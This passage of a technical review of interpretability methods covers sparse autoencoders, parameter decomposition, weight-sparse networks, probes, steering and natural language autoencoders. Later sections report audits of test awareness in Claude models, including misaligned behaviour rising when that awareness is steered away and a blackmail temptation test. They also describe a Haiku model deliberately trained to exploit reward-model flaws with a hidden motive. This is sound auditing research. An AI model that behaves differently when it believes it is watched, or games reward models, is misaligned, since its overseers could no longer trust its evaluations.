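| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

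Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had the lower error in every setting, but their numbers include two exceptions. The one for layer 8 of Llama is suspicious, because even plain K-means had less than a quarter of the SAE's error. The SAE may have done very badly on a few tokens, such as those with massive activations. The more interesting exception is layer 18 of Gemma, where an MFA matched the SAE with one choice of region and ten coordinates, though it needed a larger dictionary, with about 350,000 vectors against the SAE's 65,000.

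A mixture's main weakness is that it can't combine parts freely. Suppose an activation reflects three independent choices with 20 options each. A dictionary needs 60 directions to describe every combination, but a mixture with one region per combination needs 8,000 regions. Local subspaces reduce this number if the options lie in a small subspace, but in general each independent choice multiplies the number of regions.

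### Sums of convex shapes

The Minkowski representation hypothesis keeps the idea of landmarks but lets several sets of them combine. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, proposed it for DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled images. Their dictionary consists of points called archetypes, divided into groups. An activation is

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

where each pᵢ is a weighted average of the archetypes in group i, with weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The possible values of pᵢ form a convex shape with archetypes at its corners. The set of all sums of points from several shapes is called their Minkowski sum. For any one token, only a few of the groups contribute. An image patch showing a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" among the animals with a point near "brown" among the colours.

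The theoretical argument for the hypothesis is based on attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls. This is correct for a single image, but the value vectors, and therefore the hulls, change from image to image. The hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across images. The argument doesn't show that such archetypes exist, and it leaves out the MLP blocks.

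Fel and colleagues arrived at the hypothesis after seeing signs that DINOv2 isn't purely sparse. They trained an SAE that explained over 88% of the variance using 32,000 latents, with eight active per token. Three latents were active across the whole data set and indicated whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom. In the last layers, the position information had shrunk to a plane. The patches within a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers removed the position information.

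They then tested the hypothesis in three ways, and describe the results as preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens' activations quickly moved away from the data, while paths that went through the activations of neighbouring tokens stayed close. This is weak evidence, since a path through real activations stays near them by construction. The straight-line result also creates a difficulty for the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups of archetypes, or if the data fill only part of the shape.

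In the second test, about ten archetypes per image were enough to reconstruct its patches as accurately as the SAE did. But these archetypes were specific to each image, while the SAE used the same dictionary for all images. Any method that fits a few dimensions to each image separately might do well, so a comparison with ten principal components per image would be useful. Finally, the archetypes formed clusters whose members tended to be active together, as one would expect if they belonged to groups, though such clusters can also have other causes.

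Even if the hypothesis is true, an interpreter may not be able to tell from the activations which shapes produced them. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one of them upside down, but it is also the sum of three line segments. An interpreter could describe the same set of activations as two concepts with three options each, or as three quantities that each vary between two extremes. Fel and colleagues prove that decompositions are generally not unique, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between them. Their proof uses only the set of possible activations. How often each activation occurs might also help, since two independent triangles and three independent segments would usually distribute activations differently within the hexagon.

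### Free rotation within a subspace

The models also differ in where they put a signal that spreads over most directions:

| Model | What is sparse | Where a broadband component goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PCA | entries of S | the noise term, if there is one |
| Dense and sparse coding | the code u | Ax, if A has enough columns |
| Transcoder with a skip connection | the latents | Wx, if the component is linear in the input |
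| Subspace SAE | active groups | mostly the error |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | regions | the noise term |
| Minkowski sum | groups of archetypes | mostly the error |

Only the models with a dense dictionary or a skip connection can hold such a component, and even they don't say what its directions mean. In a factor analyzer, let Q be any rotation of the R local coordinates. Then

Wz = (WQ)(Qᵀz)

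Rotating z to Qᵀz leaves its Gaussian distribution and the covariance WWᵀ unchanged, so the model fits equally well with the columns of WQ as with those of W. A subspace SAE has the same freedom. If we replace Dₖ with DₖQ and Eₖ with QᵀEₖ, the same groups stay active and the reconstruction is identical. Fixing the length of the dictionary columns, as Dalili and Mahdavi do in practice, rules out some rotations, but for reasons unrelated to meaning. In dense and sparse coding, x has no preferred axes, so we can change its coordinates with any invertible matrix, not just a rotation.

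The number of free parameters in a rotation grows quickly with the dimension d. It is d(d − 1)/2, which is 1 for a plane, 45 for the ten local dimensions of an MFA and about 500,000 for a 1,000-dimensional subspace.

This makes it risky to label individual axes. In the region for film genres, Shafran and colleagues list one column of W that promotes words like "fantasy" and "realms", another for "sitcom" and "television", and a third for "detective" and "spy". Another training run could find a rotated set of columns that fits just as well and promotes different words, even though these look like sensible features. Shafran and colleagues accept this and treat the subspace as the unit of analysis. Their interpretability test compares an activation with its nearest and farthest neighbours in the subspace, and rotation doesn't change those distances.

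Mistral represents the months in a ring. Their order around the ring and the angles between them stay the same when the coordinates are rotated. One can therefore explain much about this representation without choosing axes, by knowing only which subspace holds the months and how they are arranged there.

To go further, an interpreter needs some other reason to prefer certain axes. As with the whole activation space, that reason can come from activation statistics, for example through ICA, or from the directions that later layers read. The interpreter can also vary one property of the input, such as the month, and see which way the activation moves.

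Without such a reason, we have only the subspace's label to explain the vectors in it. "Month of the year" explains a plane rather well, because there are only twelve positions to tell apart. In a subspace with 1,000 dimensions, we would learn almost nothing about what a particular vector means from a label like "context".

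## Can a computation be sparse when the activations are not?

An activation can spread over a thousand directions and still take part in a simple computation if only a few neurons, weights or paths affect the output. An interpreter could then explain the output without needing a short description of the activation. Similarly, a J-space component with less than a tenth of the variance determined some of Claude's answers. Researchers have looked for sparse computation in ordinary networks and have also trained networks that can only compute sparsely.

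### What a broadband input does to a weight matrix

Any weight matrix W is a sum of rank-one parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Applied to an input x, it gives

Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + (v₃·x)u₃ + …

so part c measures the input along v_c and adds a multiple of u_c to the output. If x is Gaussian and fills the whole space, every product v_c·x is nonzero and every part contributes. The computation can be sparse only if a threshold removes most of the products, or if later layers ignore most of what the parts add.

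A threshold can make a computation sparse even when its input is broadband. For example, an MLP block might have 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, each with a unit-length weight vector and a threshold of 3. A standard Gaussian input has no sparse description, but its dot product with each weight vector follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 3 for only about one input in 740. On average, about four neurons are active, so the block's output has a sparse description as a sum of about four directions.

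The four neurons explain the output, but not why they were active. Each product v_c·x adds up 768 terms, and if all of them are small, nobody can point to a few that pushed the neuron over its threshold. A computation can therefore be sparse at one layer and dense when we trace it back to the layer before. (Most current models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their inactive neurons have small values instead of zeros. The practical question is how many neurons matter.)

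Later layers can make a computation look sparse for a less interesting reason. Suppose we only want to explain the difference between the scores of two words, and this difference depends on the output through a fixed direction r. Then

r·Wx = (Wᵀr)·x

and a single part, which measures the input along Wᵀr, gives the whole answer. This is true of every matrix. As with activations, calling a computation sparse is informative only if one fixed list of parts has to serve many inputs and outputs.

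### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons, the privileged basis of an MLP, are an obvious candidate for this list, but many researchers gave up on them because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tests whether a small set of neurons can still account for a model's behaviour.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". The quantity to explain was the difference between the scores of the plural and singular verbs. They estimated each neuron's contribution as

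(activation on the original sentence − activation on the altered one) × gradient

where the gradient describes how the score difference changes with that neuron's activation. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates, set all others to their average activations, and ran the model. A circuit is faithful if the score difference survives this, and complete if the difference disappears when the circuit itself is averaged out.

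The standard method averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences, which is slow and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the attention patterns, the RMSNorm scaling factors and the gates in the activation function as constants, which makes the model linear around the given input.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, though the model has some 459,000 at each token position. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of Llama Scope latents, even though the latent circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node.

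Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from those coordinates, the circuits were about a hundred times as large as the ones built from neurons. Llama's MLP output has 4,096 coordinates, but it is a sum of 14,336 directions, one for each neuron. The neurons are therefore already an overcomplete dictionary for the output, and nobody has to train an SAE to find the code.

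The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, so taking the score difference cancels whatever the model does in both. The 200 neurons explain why Llama gives "are" a higher score than "is", but not how it predicts that a verb comes next. Setting the other neurons to their averages also preserves any dense signal that is the same in all these sentences, so the test would miss it. The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

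They also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed most answers from the capital to the state.

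These are good causal tests of the 23 neurons, but they leave the other 234 unexplained. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest grouping neurons automatically. Ranking neurons by attribution also doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, and finding that circuit is computationally hard in general.

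### Splitting the weights into parts

Neurons can't be used to divide the query and key matrices of attention into parts, and an MLP may spread one operation over many neurons. Parameter decomposition therefore learns the parts from data. A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, since UVᵀ = (UC)(C⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix C. The standard choice, the singular value decomposition, uses perpendicular directions and gives at most 768 parts for a 768 × 768 matrix. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that it therefore can't separate mechanisms in superposition.

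Their alternative, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), tries to split the network's weights into simple parts that sum to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how important each part is, then runs the network with only the sum of the k most important parts as its weights. Training adjusts the parts so that the output matches the original network's.

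Apollo Research, which developed APD, tested it on three small networks with known mechanisms. One stored features in superposition, one performed more computations than it had neurons, and one spread such computations over two layers. APD largely recovered the mechanisms, but it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some of them together. Apollo suspected that the fixed number k was the cause. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the fixed k with a learned estimate of each part's importance, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that using rank-one parts also made the method more practical.

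A related method decomposes gradients instead of weights. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) looked for a few directions in weight space that explain how each output would change. In a network with five features in two dimensions, they recovered the five feature directions almost exactly, although interference left a reconstruction error of 19%.

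### The largest full decomposition with removable parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version, VPD, to a complete language model. VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the parts leave out. A second network assigns each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The experimenters may then multiply the part by any number from g to 1. A part with g = 1 has to stay as it is, and a part with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Training minimises a weighted sum of

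- the KL divergence from the original predictions, with multipliers chosen at random
- the same divergence, with multipliers chosen to do as much damage as possible
- the sum of gᵖ over all parts, for a small positive power p
- a penalty on parts that are important on many tokens
- the squared size of Δ

The worst-case term rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. For every training text, one could invent a part that produces the right output by itself and call all other parts unimportant, but this would have no relation to how the network works. It would fail if a few of the supposedly unimportant parts were left on, which VPD requires to be harmless.

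The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Of the 38,912 parts available to VPD, about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The number of parts in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, but transcoders used almost as many latents as they were given.

The 205 parts do most of the work, but not all of it:

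| Weights left in the model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Important parts and random fractions of the others | 2.84 |
| Important parts only | 2.94 |

With only the important parts, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Restoring random fractions of the unimportant parts recovers almost half of the loss, so those thousands of parts evidently do something useful together. This looks like a sparse computation plus a diffuse remainder, though a better estimate of importance might shrink the remainder.

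VPD also falls well short of its own requirement. When an adversary had 20 steps to choose which unimportant parts to weaken, the KL divergence was 0.83. With 320 steps it was 40, so the predictions were ruined. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, since an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would never matter otherwise, but they want considerably more robustness than VPD achieved.

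### Do mechanisms add up?

Parameter decomposition assumes that mechanisms add linearly in weight space. The important assumption is that subtracting one part switches off one mechanism and leaves the others working. Requiring the parts to sum to W doesn't restrict the choice of parts, because a remainder like Δ can make up any difference.

This can go wrong even with a single ReLU neuron. Suppose its weight vector is a + b, and on input x, a·x = 1 and b·x = −2. The sum is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. Removing both a and b changes nothing, but removing b alone makes the neuron output 1. VPD therefore has to count b as important, even though the neuron contributes nothing to the network's output. In a deep network, the effect of removing one part can depend in this way on many other parts.

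Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts. This is a sparsity assumption about the weights rather than the activations, and it could hold for a network with broadband activations.

Some parts of the model are clearly not used sparsely, but a mechanism that is almost always in use can still have a simple explanation. In the second layer, one part of the query matrix was important on 96.7% of tokens and one part of the key matrix on 99.8%. Together, they direct several attention heads towards the most recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while removing any other query part had little effect.

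But two such mechanisms in the same matrix would be hard to tell apart, just as an SAE can mix two signals that are present on nearly every token. A comment in the forum thread *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that VPD would have trouble if a layer had many circuits active at every position.

### Larger models

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the cost of decomposition by looking only for the parts that process a chosen set of texts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, instead changed the objective. Their method, ASPD, approximates the output of a single matrix as

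ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

where each gate g_c is 1 if latent c is active in a sparse code of the residual stream, and 0 otherwise. They decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, but only one matrix each in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B.

To test whether a part had a coherent meaning, they gave a language model four texts on which that part was active and one on which a different part was active. The language model identified the odd one out 62% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Qwen, compared with 20% and 22% for VPD. Guessing would give 20%. VPD might do better with more tuning, but lowering its count of important parts didn't help.

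However, ASPD's gates come from a sparse code with 32 active latents, trained in part to reconstruct activations. The method works on larger models by reintroducing the assumption that activations are sparse, so its success is not evidence that a computation can be sparse when activations aren't.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to force a network to compute sparsely from the start. In 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed an early attempt at this, an activation function called SoLU. It multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight, so large values suppress small ones. The inputs (4, 1, 1, 1) become about (3.5, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). But the small values don't reach zero, and the researchers recognised that lower activity could hide a neuron's unrelated meanings without removing them.

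Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each type of node, but placed no direct limit on the residual stream, which still became sparser, as measured by kurtosis, when the weights did.

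The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that did it well when all other nodes stayed at their average values. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal. The components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so one might be able to find this circuit without knowing the task.

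Another circuit determines whether to close one or two levels of brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. This is strong evidence that they understood the mechanism. But the circuit's main components had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they left out other components with over a thousand more connections.

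The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in such models, far more than in a dense Pythia model.

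### Standard tools on known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the neurons sparse and left the weights dense. They trained five-layer models on simple children's stories and let only the K most active neurons in each MLP pass on their values. Their main model had 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active at a time. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth of the width. Within the range they tested, reducing K from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width for the same loss.

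The automated interpretability score was 0.87 for the sparse model's neurons, 0.61 for those of the dense model with the same loss, and 0.67 for those of a dense model of the same width. The sparse model completed "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", and a circuit of 11 neurons preserved 95% of that word's probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons did as well, and the median was 12. Small circuits are less surprising here than in Llama, because only 40 neurons in the entire model are active at each token. Removing the 11 neurons left 20% of the original probability, so the circuit wasn't the only route to the answer.

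Because each MLP output is exactly a sum of eight known directions, researchers can use the model to test other interpretability methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer, both with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

| Method | Normalised reconstruction error | Average cosine between a true output direction and its best match |
|---|---|---|
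| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE reconstructed 96% of the output, but its directions were poor. Even 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would give an average best-match cosine of about 0.24. The activations satisfied every assumption of the SAE, so its failure is not evidence for or against their being sparse.

The transcoder probably did better because it had to reproduce how the MLP responds to its input, which excludes many dictionaries that merely reconstruct the output. It also resembles the MLP in form, which might have given it an advantage. But it still did better when the number of active latents or the rule for selecting them changed.

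### Do sparse networks tell us about ordinary ones?

An ordinary network might be a compressed version of a sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity corresponded mostly to that of about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron's activity to that of about 150 sparse ones. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, versus 0.15 for a shuffled control.

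This shows that dense neurons can implement a sparse computation, at least approximately. Because the dense network had a sparse teacher, the result doesn't establish that dense neurons usually do so. Such compression also has limits. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of tasks, computing new features takes more width than storing them. A layer's activations may therefore hold many more features than the layer could compute.

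Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations at each layer into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model's bracket circuit also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, although the researchers had found this weakness by studying only the sparse model.

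The bracket result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the bridge experiments, because nobody trained those dense models to match the sparse one. The bridge experiments show that a translated direction affects the dense model as expected, but many directions can do that without belonging to the same circuit. Each bridge is also a kind of SAE, so it may lose any part of the dense activation that has no sparse description.

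A sparse network needs at least a hundred times as much computation as a dense network of the same ability, which is some reason to doubt that dense networks are performing sparse computations in a hidden form. Much of the extra computation could be waste, since ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, and training left many neurons unused. But part of it could be needed to replace dense computations that have no efficient sparse equivalent. To find out how large that part is, one could pass a dense model's activations through the bridges at every layer and measure how much worse its predictions become on ordinary text, not just on tasks with a known circuit.

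## What can be learned from activations without decomposing them?

Auditors often want to know one thing about a language model, such as whether it represents a prompt as a likely test. They can try to read this from the whole activation vector without decomposing it, so it matters less whether the activation is sparse or broadband. The simplest methods return a number for a property the researcher names in advance, while newer ones return a paragraph of text.

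### Linear probes and mean differences

A linear probe is a classifier that takes activations as its input. To train one, a researcher collects texts with and without some property, runs the model on them, and records the activation x at one layer, usually at the last token. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and offset b for which

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

best matches the labels, normally with a penalty on large weights. For a new text, the probe outputs p, the estimated probability that the text has the property.

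Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation of the texts without the property from the average of those with it:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The projection w·x then serves as a score.

Both methods can detect a signal that is far too diffuse for an SAE. Suppose a property shifts each of 1,000 independent coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation. A single coordinate gives an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, and any 16 of them together give 0.61. The sum of all 1,000 gives 0.99, but the researcher has to estimate the 1,000 small shifts from data. With 500 texts that have the property and 500 that don't, difference-in-means still reaches about 0.97, but with ten of each it falls to about 0.69. If an SAE had a latent for the property, ten of each might be enough to find it.

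A probe can put weight on many directions even when the property it detects is not spread over them. Take two coordinates, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s depends on the property and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s, so the probe gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ by itself contains no information about s. Difference-in-means puts all its weight on x₁, because n has the same average whether or not the property is present. The weights that work well for detecting a property may therefore be misleading about where the network represents it.

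### Do SAE latents make better probes?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with probes on whole activations. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The probes on whole activations included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

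They tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than when SAE probes were not an option.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help when the data were poor, but they found no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes. When they flipped up to half of the training labels at random, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression. SAE probes also often did worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent's AUC fell from 0.99 in English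 to 0.64 after translation into French, because the latent did not activate on the French phrase.

An SAE probe can only use information that the SAE keeps. Probes were more accurate when the SAE had a higher L0 and when the probe used more latents, as we would expect if the sparse code leaves out something useful. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the missing information is dense, and Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

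Weak baselines can also make SAE probes look better than they are. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all tokens in a text. The baseline probe used the maximum of each activation coordinate, a poor summary because the residual stream has no privileged basis. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking maxima raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline probe that learned which tokens to attend to.

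SAE latents had one advantage in a test on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled for grammaticality. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the regression was trained on labels that included the errors, while the SAE was trained without labels. Logistic regression could still reveal many of the same errors, so the SAE wasn't necessary for finding the labeling problem.

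### Steering with one direction

Researchers can also use a difference-in-means direction to steer a model. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. SAEs did worse than simple baselines on both tasks.

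A language model gives the steered text separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so a method gets no credit for including the concept in nonsensical text.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels had held SAEs back. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labeled a latent "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts about baseball and on few in other posts. They also filtered for latents likely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these latents came close on several sites to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added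 matrices, but prompting still did better.

This narrows the gap, but Jørgensen and Hansen's test is easier than the one in *AxBench* in two ways. *AxBench* starts with a concept and measures how well each method can steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the latents that best match some tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, while *AxBench* used one strength for all. Their results show that an SAE contains some good steering directions, but not that it has one for an arbitrary concept.

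Steering with an SAE also doesn't require the SAE to explain the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen set one latent to a chosen value α and add the reconstruction error back, so the new activation is

x + (α − z)d

where z is the latent's original value and d its direction. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including any dense component. The comparison with difference-in-means is therefore a comparison of two ways to choose a single direction. Consistent with this, SAEs with low and high L0 steered about equally well.

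Dense steering vectors have already been useful in safety tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, they computed such vectors from the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement.

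### Turning activations into text

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher chose in advance. The Jacobian lens is less restricted, since it scores every word in the vocabulary. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a linear map to each and combines the maps with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The combined map is still linear. It reveals intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, but it returns a list of words rather than a statement about them.

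In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. They recorded activations from conversations with a known property, such as an instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, and paired them with questions and answers about that property. Other researchers call such models activation oracles. Training them requires cases where the answer is already known, so it is uncertain how well they work on other cases.

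Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such answers by using text as the code of an autoencoder. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
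2. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

Without preparation, the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation as a token. The researchers first train both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote of ordinary text. At that stage the NLA explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raises this to 60% to 80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier behaviour helps keep the descriptions readable.

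The two copies could develop a private code that hides the activation in odd word choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the explained variance seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the text. A short text can therefore describe much of an activation, whether or not the activation also has a sparse description. However, the reconstruction relies heavily on what the reconstructor, a large nonlinear network, has learned about which activations go with which texts. The unexplained 20% to 40% of the variance could also still contain a broadband signal.

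### Plausible descriptions that are wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has read. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. General themes were more often correct than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

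The training objective may preserve some of these errors. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Naming the wrong chronicle, for example, still gives the reconstructor the correct topic, Korean history. These differences were too noisy on individual texts to separate true claims from false ones.

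Activation oracles have similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question could shift the oracles' scores by about ten points. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation involving memorable brand names. A question also suggests what kind of answer to give, which makes such inventions harder to recognise.

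A description's claims about what a model suspects or intends are harder to check than its claims about the text. The researchers tested whether descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations changed as expected when the model was made more or less likely to suspect a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing test awareness if the description of any sampled token did. Adding a steering vector for test awareness increased the count in all six evaluations, and subtracting it decreased the count. Making the prompts more realistic never increased the count.

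According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested. These percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure the model's degree of belief, since sampling more tokens would raise them. The method also misses cases. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not mention this suspicion.

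### An audit for a hidden motive

An NLA can also help when nobody knows what to ask. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI responses, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents, including a fictional academic paper. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind such habits without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed individual habits but not what connected them.

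This is good evidence that NLAs are useful to auditors, but weaker evidence about what the activations contained. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the invented documents. It might have got only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and filled in the rest from its weights. However, an NLA at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive. It presumably started with the same information, so the activation must make some difference. A verbaliser that began as a copy of the unaltered Haiku would be a better test.

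NLAs require a lot of compute, which limits how widely anyone can use them. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the preparatory stage. Describing a single activation then takes hundreds of tokens of output, compared with one dot product for a linear probe, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Why laboratories changed their priorities

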